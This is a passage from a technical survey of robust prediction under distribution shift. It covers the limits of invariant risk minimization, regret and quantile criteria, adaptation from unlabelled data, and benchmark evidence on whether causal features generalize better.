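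Even when invariance is enforced exactly, there may be several invariant predictors, and training risk may favour the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct two readings that each take the values −1, 0 and 1 and each have a stable relationship with the target, though no invariant predictor can use both. On the scale used here, predicting from the first reading has a risk of 0.235 in every environment. Predicting from the second has a risk between 0.228 and 0.25, because the uninformative value 0 is more common in some environments. If 0 is rare in every training environment, IRM selects the second reading, whose predictions approach a constant in the worst environment. Requiring the joint distribution of target and representation to be the same in every environment would select the first reading, but in other problems that stricter rule permits only a constant predictor.

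The other problem is sampling error. In any finite sample, estimated rates differ slightly even when the true ones agree. To imitate this, Kamath and colleagues took three environments like those of Coloured MNIST, with colour flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and perturbed the rates slightly. The share of labels that disagree with the digit, truly 0.25 in each environment, became 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. Only the constant predictor then satisfied the exact zero-derivative condition. This collapse comes from finite data rather than an adversary, since the digit's true relation to the label is stable. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids it, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose one.

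### Fewer environments than unstable features

With many features, unstable ones can combine into a feature that looks stable. Suppose two laboratory readings have averages of 1 and 2 in ill patients at one hospital, and 2 and 1 at another. In healthy patients the averages have the opposite sign, and the noise in each reading is independent with variance 1. Neither reading is invariant, but their sum averages 3 in ill patients and −3 in healthy ones at both hospitals, so it passes the test. At a third hospital, where the averages in ill patients are −1 and −2, the sum averages −3 in ill patients and 3 in healthy ones, so a predictor that learned to use it at the first two hospitals would usually be wrong.

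Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that this holds generally for a linear mixture of normally distributed features. If there are more training environments than unstable features, IRM recovers the best predictor based on the stable ones, barring coincidences. Otherwise, some combination of unstable features also satisfies the constraint and lowers the training risk, so minimizing the IRM objective favours a predictor that uses it. In some cases, a predictor based *only* on unstable features satisfies the constraint and makes fewer training errors than the stable predictor. Image data has perhaps thousands of unstable features and only a handful of environments, so the environments are unlikely to outnumber the unstable features.

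The problem is worse for non-linear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for cases near the training environments and behaves like one trained on the pooled data for all others. With many unstable features, almost every training case is near the training environments, so the predictor's penalty is exponentially small and it appears invariant on the training data. In an environment far enough from those in training, the predictor behaves like the pooled one on nearly every case. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, its error rate is at least about 97.5%.

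The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training a neural network would find it. Still, the objective was supposed to exclude such predictors, and with few environments it cannot. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that with enough training environments to cover the possibilities, pooled training could be expected to do just as well as IRM.

### When the frequency of the target changes

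All the hospitals so far have had the same share of ill patients. Suppose instead that half the patients are ill at one hospital and 20% at another. The best constant prediction is then 0.5 at the first and 0.2 at the second, so even a constant predictor is no longer invariant.

Nor is the outside laboratory's blood test, which is wrong for 20% of patients everywhere. A patient with a positive test is ill with probability 0.8 at the first hospital but only

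$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5$$

at the second. The test works in exactly the same way at both. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, show that this is typical when the target causes the features: usually no representation at all satisfies the IRM constraint. The gradient penalty conceals the problem, since it always admits a prediction of zero.

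Their remedy is to reweight the cases so that the target has the same frequency in every environment. If each case is weighted in proportion to $P_0(Y)/P_e(Y)$, with $P_0$ set to one half, the target has probability 0.8 after a positive test at both hospitals, so the test meets the invariance condition. Wang and Veitch note that IRM users often balance their data this way without mentioning it. They regard this as a change in the assumed causal structure, and report that IRM fails on a simplified Coloured MNIST if the label frequency differs between environments and the data are not rebalanced. The balanced predictor is not guaranteed to be optimal at a new hospital, but its loss there rises only in proportion to the change in the target's frequency.

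Balancing is wrong if the features cause the target. If the two hospitals differ because more patients at one were exposed, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]$ is already invariant, and reweighting by illness would make it differ between hospitals. The user must therefore still know the direction of causation, which is part of the causal graph that IRM was meant to avoid needing.

A successor from October 2026 tries to learn the structure as well. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three candidate conditions:

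- the representation is independent of the environment given the target;
- the target is independent of the environment given the representation;
- the representation is independent of the environment.

Each invariance condition suits a different causal structure, and enforcing the wrong one can discard the signal. The method measures how far a representation violates each condition, using a statistic that is zero only under independence, and gradually shifts the weight to the condition it can come closest to satisfying.

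A constant satisfies the first and third conditions perfectly, so a small violation alone does not identify the structure. The argument also depends on prediction error, because only the right condition should be achievable by a representation that still predicts well. The training environments must also differ in the distribution of the features, of the features given the target, and of the target given the features. Two hospitals that differ in only one of these ways would not meet this assumption. Behnam and Wang report that the method recovered the true structure in simulations and, on Coloured MNIST, beat methods that use a fixed condition.

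### Equalizing the risks

David Krueger and co-authors proposed *risk extrapolation* in 2020. It penalizes differences in risk across the training environments instead of differences in the best predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the penalty as $\beta$ times the variance of these risks, added to the objective.

With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and forecasts of $1/2 \pm t$, the two risks differ by $0.2t$, and minimizing the average risk plus the penalty gives

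$$t = \frac{0.35}{1 + \beta/100}.$$

At $\beta = 100$, the forecasts are 0.675 and 0.325. They approach 1/2 gradually as $\beta$ grows, without the jump that the gradient penalty produces. If exposure is available, predicting from it alone has a risk of 0.1875 at both hospitals and zero penalty.

However, the causal predictor does not always have equal risk across environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, in a linear model under squared loss, the causal predictor is the unique lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risk in every environment, provided the environments differ enough. The theorem requires the causal predictor's own risk to be the same in every environment. This assumption fails if the target is noisier in some environments. It also fails in the example with illness rates of 90% and 40%, where the causal predictor's risk depends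 on the share of exposed patients, so risk extrapolation penalizes the correct predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to risk extrapolation.

### What training data reveal about unseen shifts

Kamath and colleagues give conditions under which invariance across training hospitals extends to other hospitals. They consider environments described by a few parameters, such as a flip rate. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that power series describe them, and the features take finitely many values, almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor. This is because a conditional mean that changes anywhere in the class has probability zero of being the same in two randomly chosen environments. Continuity alone is not enough, because a relationship can hold over the first quarter of the parameter range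 and then start to change, and even infinitely many training environments from that quarter would not reveal the change.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for unrestricted new environments. If a representation learned from the training data beats a constant in some new environment, it does worse than a constant in infinitely many others. The proof starts with a kind of case that never occurred in training and for which the representation leads to a different prediction from the constant. It then builds an environment around such cases in which the constant's prediction is the true label. Because these cases never occurred in training, the training data don't contradict that environment.

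Similar limits hold in causal models. Christiansen and colleagues showed that different causal models can produce identical training data yet require different coefficients. When several models fit the data equally well, one option is to choose coefficients that limit the worst-case error across all of them.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out what that involves. In their linear model,

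$$X = A + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta^{*\top} X + \xi,$$

where the shift $A$ varies between environments and is independent of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$, which may be correlated with each other. The training environments determine $\beta^*$ only in the directions in which $A$ has varied. In any other direction, the data fit many values of $\beta^*$, and each value implies a different worst-case risk for the same predictor. The worst-case risk is then only *partially identified*: the data narrow it down to a set. Kostin and colleagues minimize the largest value in that set.

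The downstream example with $X = Y + N$ and a single training environment shows the effect. One explanation of the data is that $X$ is an effect of $Y$, so shifting $X$ by $v$ leaves the target alone. Another is that $X$ causes $Y$ with some coefficient $\alpha$ and a hidden variable accounts for the rest of the correlation, so the same shift moves the target by $\alpha v$. No record from this environment can distinguish them. If all we know is that $\alpha$ lies between $-C$ and $C$, and the shift satisfies $\mathbb{E}[v^2] \leq \gamma'$, the predictor $bX$ with $b \geq 0$ has worst-case risk

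$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma'(C + b)^2.$$

The best coefficient is $b = (1 - \gamma' C)/(2 + \gamma')$ until $\gamma'$ reaches $1/C$, and zero from then on.

| Limit $\gamma'$ on the unseen shift | Coefficient, $X$ known not to cause $Y$ | Coefficient, $C = 0.5$ | Coefficient, $C = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
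| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When the causal structure was known, an independent shift of finite size never made the minimax predictor drop the feature. When the structure is unknown, the predictor drops the feature at some finite shift size, even though the adversary still cannot see the target.

The general formula has the same form. For a predictor with coefficients $b$, the worst-case risk is

$$R_0(b) + \gamma\,(\beta^S - b)^\top M\,(\beta^S - b) + \gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \lVert R^\top b\rVert\big)^2.$$

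The first term is the risk in an unshifted reference environment. The second covers shifts in directions seen in training, where $\beta^S$ is the part of $\beta^*$ that the data determine and $M$ describes those shifts. The third covers shifts in new directions, given by the columns of $R$, and $C_{\ker}$ bounds the undetermined part of $\beta^*$. If $\gamma'$ is large enough, the best predictor has $R^\top b = 0$, so it ignores the new directions, which Kostin and colleagues call *abstaining*, and still uses the others. For smaller $\gamma'$, the best predictor lies between this abstaining predictor and an ordinary fit.

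Even the abstaining predictor's risk grows in proportion to $\gamma'$, because the shift may move the target. No method can avoid this growth, but some make it steeper. In the one-feature example, there is no training shift to learn from, so anchor regression returns the least-squares coefficient of 0.5. With $C = 1$, its worst-case risk grows by 2.25 for each unit of $\gamma'$, compared with 1 for the abstaining predictor. The 2026 method of Berarducci and colleagues does not cover shifts in new directions either.

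Whether the predictor abstains from using the feature depends on what one assumes about the unknown coefficient $\alpha$. The bound lets $\alpha$ range from $-C$ to $C$, so the best coefficient under very large shifts is the midpoint, zero. If an expert knew that $\alpha$ was between 0.4 and 0.6, the best coefficient under such shifts would be 0.5, and the predictor would still use the feature. The bound has to come from outside the data, as the size of the shift did for the earlier methods.

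Kostin and colleagues tested the predictor on single-cell gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. They trained each model on untreated cells and cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out. The test cells came from the same knockout, from a knockout of another predictor gene, or from a mixture.

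When all the test cells came from the knockout seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When some came from an unseen knockout, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The predictor that allows for unseen directions then did better than all three, by a margin that grew with the share of unseen knockouts, and its error stayed relatively stable as the test cells moved further from the untreated average. The data may not follow the linear model that the optimality proof assumes, so the proof does not cover this result. The ranking still changed as the theory predicts, since anchor regression and DRIG, which protect against the shifts seen in training, helped only when the test shifts were the same ones.

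## Other criteria: regret, quantiles and adaptation

The methods so far keep worst-case risk as the criterion and avoid collapse by limiting how environments can differ. One could instead keep the environments and change the criterion. Under worst-case risk, the coin-toss hospital determines the minimax predictor even though no predictor does well there, and other criteria give that hospital less influence.

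### Regret

Regret measures how much worse a predictor does in an environment than the best predictor for that environment. The predictor with forecasts $1/2 \pm t$ has risk $\tfrac14 + t^2 - t(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is lowest at $t = (1-2\varepsilon)/2$. Subtracting the lowest risk leaves

$$\text{regret} = \left(t - \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2.$$

The constant forecast has zero regret at the coin-toss hospital. At a hospital where the marks are always right, its regret is 0.25, because a predictor that follows the marks makes no errors there.

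If $\varepsilon$ can be anything from 0 to 1/2, the best $t$ ranges from 1/2 down to 0. The midpoint, $t = 0.25$, minimizes the largest regret and gives forecasts of 0.75 and 0.25. Minimizing worst-case risk over the same range gives the constant forecast. If $\varepsilon$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the best $t$ ranges from 1/2 down to −1/2, the midpoint is zero, and both criteria give the constant forecast.

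| Flip rates in the class | Forecast for a marked patient, minimax risk | Its largest regret | Forecast for a marked patient, minimax regret | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 only | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

So an uninformative environment is not enough to cause collapse under regret. For flip rates between $a$ and $b$, the minimax-regret value is $t = (1-a-b)/2$, which is zero only if the range is centered on 1/2. If flip rates run from 0.1 to 1, $t$ is −0.05, and the predictor treats a mark as slight evidence of health. The user must therefore know both ends of the range, whereas only the upper end mattered for worst-case risk with a cap below 1/2.

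*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) develops this criterion for learning from data. Its opening example is the case of flip rates from 0 to 1/2 in another notation. Agarwal and Zhang point out that minimax regret does not give better results in every environment. In the hospital example, the constant predictor has lower risk than the minimax-regret predictor wherever the flip rate exceeds 0.375.

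Regret has a clear advantage when environments differ in noise but one predictor is close to the best in all of them. In the earlier example with illness rates of 90% and 40%, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 for exposed patients tied under worst-case risk. If exposure is the only feature, the correct forecasts have zero regret at every hospital, while forecasting 0.6 for exposed patients has a regret of 0.09 at a hospital where everyone is exposed.

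Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where worst-case risk arguably chooses better. With slightly rounded numbers, three predictors have these risks in two environments:

| Predictor | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects B, which does 0.01 better than C in the first environment and 0.5 worse in the second. The choice is due to predictor A, which is useless in the second environment but whose perfect score in the first gives B and C large, nearly equal regrets there.

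To estimate regret from training data, Agarwal and Zhang assume that every test environment is a reweighting of the training environment, with no case weighted more than $B$ times. If the training flip rate is 0.1, each wrong mark needs a weight of 5 to match the coin-toss hospital and a weight of 10 to match fully reversed marks. If the training marks were always right, no reweighting could produce a wrong one. With $n$ training cases and a finite set of reweightings, the learned predictor's largest regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most order $B/\sqrt{n}$, apart from terms for the complexity of the problem. The bound improves to order $B/n$ for squared loss and a convex set of predictors if some predictor has zero regret in every test environment.

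Ordinary training on some mixture of the environments would give the same solution. For flip rates from 0 to 1/2, half of the mixture has marks that are always right and half has marks set by coin toss. One mark in four is then wrong, so the best forecast for a marked patient is 0.75.

### Quantiles

Another way to reduce the influence of extreme hospitals is to take into account how common they are. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) assumes that training and test environments are random draws from one distribution over environments, so each predictor has a distribution of risks. *Quantile risk minimization* chooses the predictor whose risk has the lowest $\alpha$-quantile, which is the smallest value that the risk does not exceed in at least a share $\alpha$ of environments. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the median risk. At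 $\alpha = 1$ it is the worst-case risk, except that it ignores environments with probability zero.

Suppose the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.6 across hospitals. For positive $t$, the risk rises with $\varepsilon$, so the median risk is the risk at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. It reaches its minimum of 0.21 at $t = 0.2$, where the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing the worst-case risk gives the constant predictor, because the range includes 1/2. Minimizing the $\alpha$-quantile of risk also gives the constant once $\alpha$ is at least 5/6, since one hospital in six has a flip rate above 1/2. However, the 0.7/0.3 predictor chosen by the median does worse than the constant in the third of hospitals where the flip rate exceeds 0.4.

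Minimizing the average risk, or the largest regret, also gives $t = 0.2$ here, but only because the distribution is symmetric. If 90% of hospitals had a flip rate of 0.1 and 10% had fully reversed marks, minimizing the 0.9-quantile would give the training forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1. Their risk of 0.81 at the remaining hospitals does not enter the criterion.

When the distribution over environments is known, whether the causal predictor returns as $\alpha$ approaches 1 depends on how far that distribution extends. Eastwood and colleagues simulate a target with one cause and one effect, where the noise in the effect varies between environments and has no upper limit. The predictor with the lowest median risk gives the effect a weight of 2/3. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this weight tends to 0 and the weight on the cause tends to 1. If the noise had an upper limit, the weight on the effect would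 stay positive.

In practice the distribution has to be estimated from the training risks, so the result depends on the shape of the estimated tail. The simplest version of the algorithm fits a normal distribution, whose $\alpha$-quantile is the mean risk plus $z_\alpha$ standard deviations. Because $z_\alpha$ grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the solution tends to the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risk in every training environment. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this is the causal predictor under the conditions already given for risk extrapolation, chiefly that the model is linear and the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.

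Estimating the tail with a normal distribution can cause a collapse that the training range alone would not. With two training hospitals at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the average risk of the $1/2 \pm t$ predictor is $\tfrac14 + t^2 - 0.7t$, and the sample standard deviation of its two risks is about $0.14t$. The forecast for a marked patient is 0.76 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $\alpha = 0.99$, and it reaches 1/2 when $1-\alpha$ is about four in ten million. If future flip rates stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, even the worst-case forecast would be 0.8. The collapse occurs because the normal distribution allows for risks far beyond those at either hospital.

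With more environments, the data determine more of the tail. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of cases in each grow. They suggest sampling 100 American hospitals at random, training with the desired $\alpha$ and deploying the system to all hospitals. It should then succeed at a new hospital with probability close to $\alpha$. They acknowledge that real environments are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals may differ from old ones.

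They tested the method on animal photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the risk at the 90th percentile of test cameras was 1.81, compared with 2.73 for pooled training, and the average risk was 0.98, compared with 1.31. On a collection of molecules with tens of thousands of environments, $\alpha = 0.99$ reduced the worst test risk from 16.04 to 7.16, an improvement not visible in the average, which rose slightly from 0.051 to 0.053.

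### Unlabelled records from the new hospital

Regret and quantile criteria still select one rule for all hospitals. If a batch of records from the new hospital is available before any prediction is due, the rule can depend on that batch, even if nobody has checked the diagnoses.

The simplest thing to look at is how many records carry a mark. If a share $\pi$ of patients is ill, that frequency is

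$$P(X = 1) = \pi(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\pi)\varepsilon = \pi + (1 - 2\pi)\varepsilon.$$

With balanced labels, the share of marked records is 1/2 for every $\varepsilon$, so the batch gives no information about $\varepsilon$. If 80% of patients are ill, the share is $0.8 - 0.6\varepsilon$, so a hospital that marks 62% of its records has a flip rate of 0.3. The best forecasts there are 0.90 for marked patients and 0.63 for unmarked ones, with a risk of 0.143, compared with 0.16 for the constant forecast of 0.8.

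This adaptation lowers the regret but not the worst-case risk, which is still 0.16 because no predictor beats the constant at the coin-toss hospital. With enough records, the adaptive predictor matches each hospital's best predictor, while the constant does so only where marks are uninformative.

The calculation is correct only if the share of ill patients stays at 80%. If the share is really 70% and the flip rate is 0.1, then 66% of records carry a mark, and the formula gives a flip rate of 0.23. Marks must also be wrong equally often for ill and healthy patients. A hospital that marks a random 62% of its records produces the same frequency as a flip rate of 0.3, but its marks carry no information about illness. If staff may mark records in any way, every frequency is compatible with an uninformative mark, and the collapse argument applies again to each batch. The estimate also needs a large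 enough batch. From 100 records, its standard error is about 0.08 when 80% of patients are ill but about 0.5 when 55% are.

A stable feature can remove most of these difficulties. Suppose the record includes exposure, 75% of exposed and 25% of unexposed patients are ill, and the staff's marks depend only on the illness. The share of exposed patients with a mark is then $0.75 - 0.5\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ can be computed from that share even with balanced labels. If marks are wrong at different rates for ill and healthy patients, the shares of marked patients among the exposed and the unexposed give two equations for the two rates.

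*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a later paper by Eastwood and others, turns this idea into a general method. It first uses the stable feature to draw a provisional label $\hat{Y}$ for each patient in the new batch: ill with probability 0.75 if exposed and 0.25 if not. It then measures how the provisional label depends on the mark and corrects for the label's errors:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X) = \frac{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid X) + a_0 - 1}{a_0 + a_1 - 1}.$$

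Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the probabilities that the provisional label is right for healthy and ill patients. Both can be computed without true labels, and both are 0.625 in this example. At a hospital with a flip rate of 0.9, 40% of marked patients receive the provisional label "ill", and the correction gives $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$, which is the true proportion of marked patients who are ill. The last step combines the two features by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the overall illness rate. For an exposed patient with a mark, the forecast is 0.25. The risk at this hospital is 0.080, compared with 0.1875 for exposure alone.

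With unlimited unlabelled data, any dependence between the stable feature and the target is enough, although a weaker feature requires more data. In a simulation with the same structure, the stable feature was right 75% of the time. The unstable feature was right 95% and 70% of the time in training but 10% in the test. Adaptation raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2%, where the best possible was 90%. On Coloured MNIST it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on labelled test data.

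The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the target. If staff ignored the illness and marked 70% of exposed patients and 30% of unexposed ones, the unlabelled records would look exactly like those of the training hospital, but the mark would give no information about the illness beyond what exposure gives. The adaptive predictor would keep its training forecasts and have a risk of 0.295. The condition is not always necessary, however. Adaptation raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% in a second simulation that violated it.

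### Proxies for an unrecorded cause

Adaptation can also help when the stable feature is missing. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a target with one recorded cause $C$ and one unrecorded cause $U$:

$$Y = U + C + N_Y, \qquad X = U - C + N_X.$$

All the variables on the right are independent and standard normal in training. The feature $X$ is a *proxy* for $U$, not an effect of $Y$. If nothing shifts, predicting from $C$ alone has a risk of 2, and adding $X$ lowers it to 1.5.

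Whether to keep the proxy depends on the shift. If the mean of $U$ moves by $\delta$, the risk is $2 + \delta^2$ without the proxy and $1.5 + 0.25\delta^2$ with it, so the proxy becomes more valuable. If $X$ gains extra noise of variance $w$, the risk stays at 2 without the proxy but rises to $1.5 + 0.25w$ with it, so the proxy increases the risk once $w$ exceeds 2. When the mean of $U$ varies, a search for invariant feature sets finds none, not even the recorded cause. If the search then falls back on the pooled mean, its risk is higher in every environment than that of using $C$ alone.

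Zuo and Wang's method learns when to use which features:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Measure the risk of each predictor in each training environment.
3. Learn a rule that maps a summary of an environment's unlabelled features, such as their standard deviations and correlations, to the set with the lowest risk.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary and use the predictor that the rule selects, or a weighted average of the predictors.

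In the example, noise in $X$ raises its standard deviation and weakens its correlation with $C$, so the rule can detect the noise. Zuo and Wang prove that, if training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution, the learned rule approaches the best rule of its type as the numbers of environments and cases grow. Some training environments must disrupt the proxy for the rule to learn when to drop it.

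No rule of this kind works if two shifts leave the same trace. Noise of variance $w$ in $U$ and noise of variance $w$ in $X$ both raise the variance of $X$ from 3 to $3 + w$ and change nothing else about the recorded features. But the first makes the proxy more informative and the second makes it less so. At $w = 6$, the risks are:

| Source of the extra noise | Risk using $C$ | Risk using $C$ and $X$ |
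|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded cause $U$ | 8 | 3 |
| Proxy $X$ | 2 | 3 |

The unlabelled data have the same distribution in both cases, so no method based on them can distinguish the two. Choosing between the cases requires outside knowledge about which variable is likely to shift.

In simulations without such pairs, the adaptive rule had a mean squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. With few training environments and very noisy targets, the rule did worse than always using the proxy (2.80 against 2.49). A *contextual* predictor, in which every coefficient may vary with the summary, had a lower error than the rule (1.81). But with eight irrelevant features, its error rose to 3.02, while the rule's rose only to 2.15.

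The bicycle rental data used earlier to test anchor regression give a similar ranking. With each day as an environment, the adaptive rule had an error of 33.78, least squares 35.08 and the contextual predictor 30.37. A search for features that were invariant across days accepted no set, so it predicted a constant, with an error of 47.44. On census data from 51 states and territories, Zuo and Wang's method predicted log income with an error of 0.6140, barely below the 0.6165 for least squares. The contextual predictor's error was slightly lower, at 0.6134, but it rose to 1.18 with a simpler, fixed summary, mainly because Alaska lay far outside the range of the training states.

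### Policies that are told of the shift

Adaptation is easiest when the agent is told exactly what has changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to do well in that case. Their agent makes a decision after seeing some features. Its utility depends on the decision and on the state of the world, which the decision does not affect. A shift $\sigma$ replaces the value of a variable with some function of that value, such as a constant or its opposite, or chooses at random among several such changes. The agent's policy, $\pi(d \mid \text{features}, \sigma)$, takes the shift as an input.

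Suppose the agent has an optimal policy for every such shift, and the best policy is not the same in all environments. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all causal models, these policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility. If the regret is at most a small $\delta$, one can still recover an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to compute good policies for all these shifts.

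One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a known treatment. The hospital example shows how the doctor's decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a treatment cures a random share $q$ of patients before staff mark the records. The doctor must declare each marked patient ill or healthy. At $q = 0.8$, 9% of all patients are ill and marked and 9% are healthy and marked, so the best declaration switches from "ill" to "healthy". In general, it switches at $q = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. Someone who sees only the doctor's declarations can vary $q$, find the switch and calculate the flip rate.

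The switch also depends on the direction of causation. If marks caused the illness, with the same training data, the cure would not change who has a mark, and the switch would come at $q = 0.44$. At $q = 0.6$, the doctor should declare a marked patient "ill" if the illness causes the mark and "healthy" if the mark causes the illness. The doctor cannot tell which case holds from the training records, but could tell from a batch of unlabelled records from the ward, because the cure reduces the number of marks only if the illness causes them.

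The theorem does not imply that every robust predictor contains a causal model. The constant forecast of 1/2 is minimax over all flip rates, yet it reveals nothing about the marks. The theorem requires low regret under every shift, so it does not apply to this constant, whose regret reaches 0.25. No fixed rule can meet that requirement in this example, because the best forecast for a marked patient ranges from 0 to 1. A policy that receives the flip rate can meet it by forecasting $1 - \varepsilon$. Richens and Everitt note that the theorem also covers agents who are not told of the shift but still keep their regret low, for example by inferring the shift from what they observe.

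According to an Alignment Forum commentary, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, supplying the shift as an input is unrealistic because real agents have to detect changes through senses that are part of the world. The commentary also argues that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent about many shifts, but the agent need not store or use such a model. The restriction to decisions that leave the world unchanged matters less, since *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result without it.

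*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes that an agent who is not told of the shift keep a joint probability distribution over the current state of the world and the environment, and use it to plan. The agent then needs an initial probability for each possible environment, which worst-case risk was meant to avoid requiring.

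## Do invariant predictors do better on real shifts?

In Coloured MNIST and the light tunnel, researchers disrupted a relationship on purpose, and ordinary training on all features then did badly. Most real datasets contain only the shifts that happened to occur, and predictors trained on all features have usually done at least as well on them as causal or invariant ones.

### Sixteen tabular tasks

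Nastl and Hardt (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024) compared predictors trained on causal features with predictors trained on all features. They used 16 classification tasks, such as predicting diabetes, income, voting and death in hospital. The records in each task come from several domains (environments), such as regions, racial groups or types of insurance, and they used some domains only for testing.

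The pair sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causal. They called obesity and diet "arguably causal", because a diagnosis also changes how people eat. They labeled high blood pressure "anti-causal", meaning an effect of diabetes. They then trained about 42,000 models and selected the best by accuracy in the training domains.

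| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in new domains, all features against causal features | All features better, up to error bars, in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Loss of accuracy between old and new domains | Significantly smaller with all features in 7 of 16 |
| Causal features with and without the target's effects | Adding the effects raised accuracy in new domains in 5 of 5 |
| IRM, risk extrapolation and three similar methods against standard models on arguably causal features | No improvement in 8 of 8 |

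In seven tasks, models trained on causal features essentially predicted the more common label for everyone. This resembles worst-case collapse, but it can happen without an adversary. If 10% of people have a disease and the known risk factors raise the chance to 30%, "healthy" is still the most accurate label for everyone. Using the risk factors would improve squared loss but not accuracy. The choice of measure does not explain the overall result, though, because Nastl and Hardt found the same result with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

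### Changes in the frequency of the target

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, which Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They chose 15 tasks in which well-tuned standard models had significantly different accuracy in new domains. The drop in accuracy ranged from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in other regions, to 34.49, for predicting whether students at other schools would answer their next question correctly. None of the 19 methods they compared, including IRM and risk extrapolation, consistently beat baselines such as boosted decision trees. Some robust methods lost less accuracy in new domains but were also less accurate in the old ones.

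Accuracy in the old and new domains had a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods, probably in part because some tasks are easier in every domain. Accuracy in the old domains and the change in the target's frequency together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy in the new domains. The collapse theorem keeps this frequency fixed. A change in frequency can have many causes, so we cannot tell from these figures which mechanisms changed.

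Image benchmarks had already shown a similar pattern. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests nine algorithms on the same seven datasets with three ways of selecting a model. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best published results on all seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting models. IRM, for example, needs such a rule to set its penalty weight.

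### Four explanations

Researchers have explained these results in several ways, and each explanation makes a further prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Real shifts are far from adversarial | Causal features win only once other relationships weaken a great deal |
| The causal features were misclassified or incomplete | The target's relationship to its supposed causes changes between domains |
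| The benchmarks leave out harmful shifts | Where a correlation really breaks, models that do better in training do worse in the test |
| The methods were poorly estimated | Results depend heavily on the implementation and the amount of data |

### How far a correlation must weaken

The hospital example shows how large a shift must be before the invariant rule does better. With exposure recorded and a training flip rate of 0.1, the most accurate rule follows the mark, so its accuracy is $1-\varepsilon$ at a hospital with flip rate $\varepsilon$. A rule based on exposure alone is right for 75% of patients everywhere, so following the mark is better at every hospital with a flip rate below 0.25. On a benchmark with flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2, following the mark would be more accurate in every comparison, even if a flip rate of 0.9 were possible elsewhere.

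Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulated the same effect with

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

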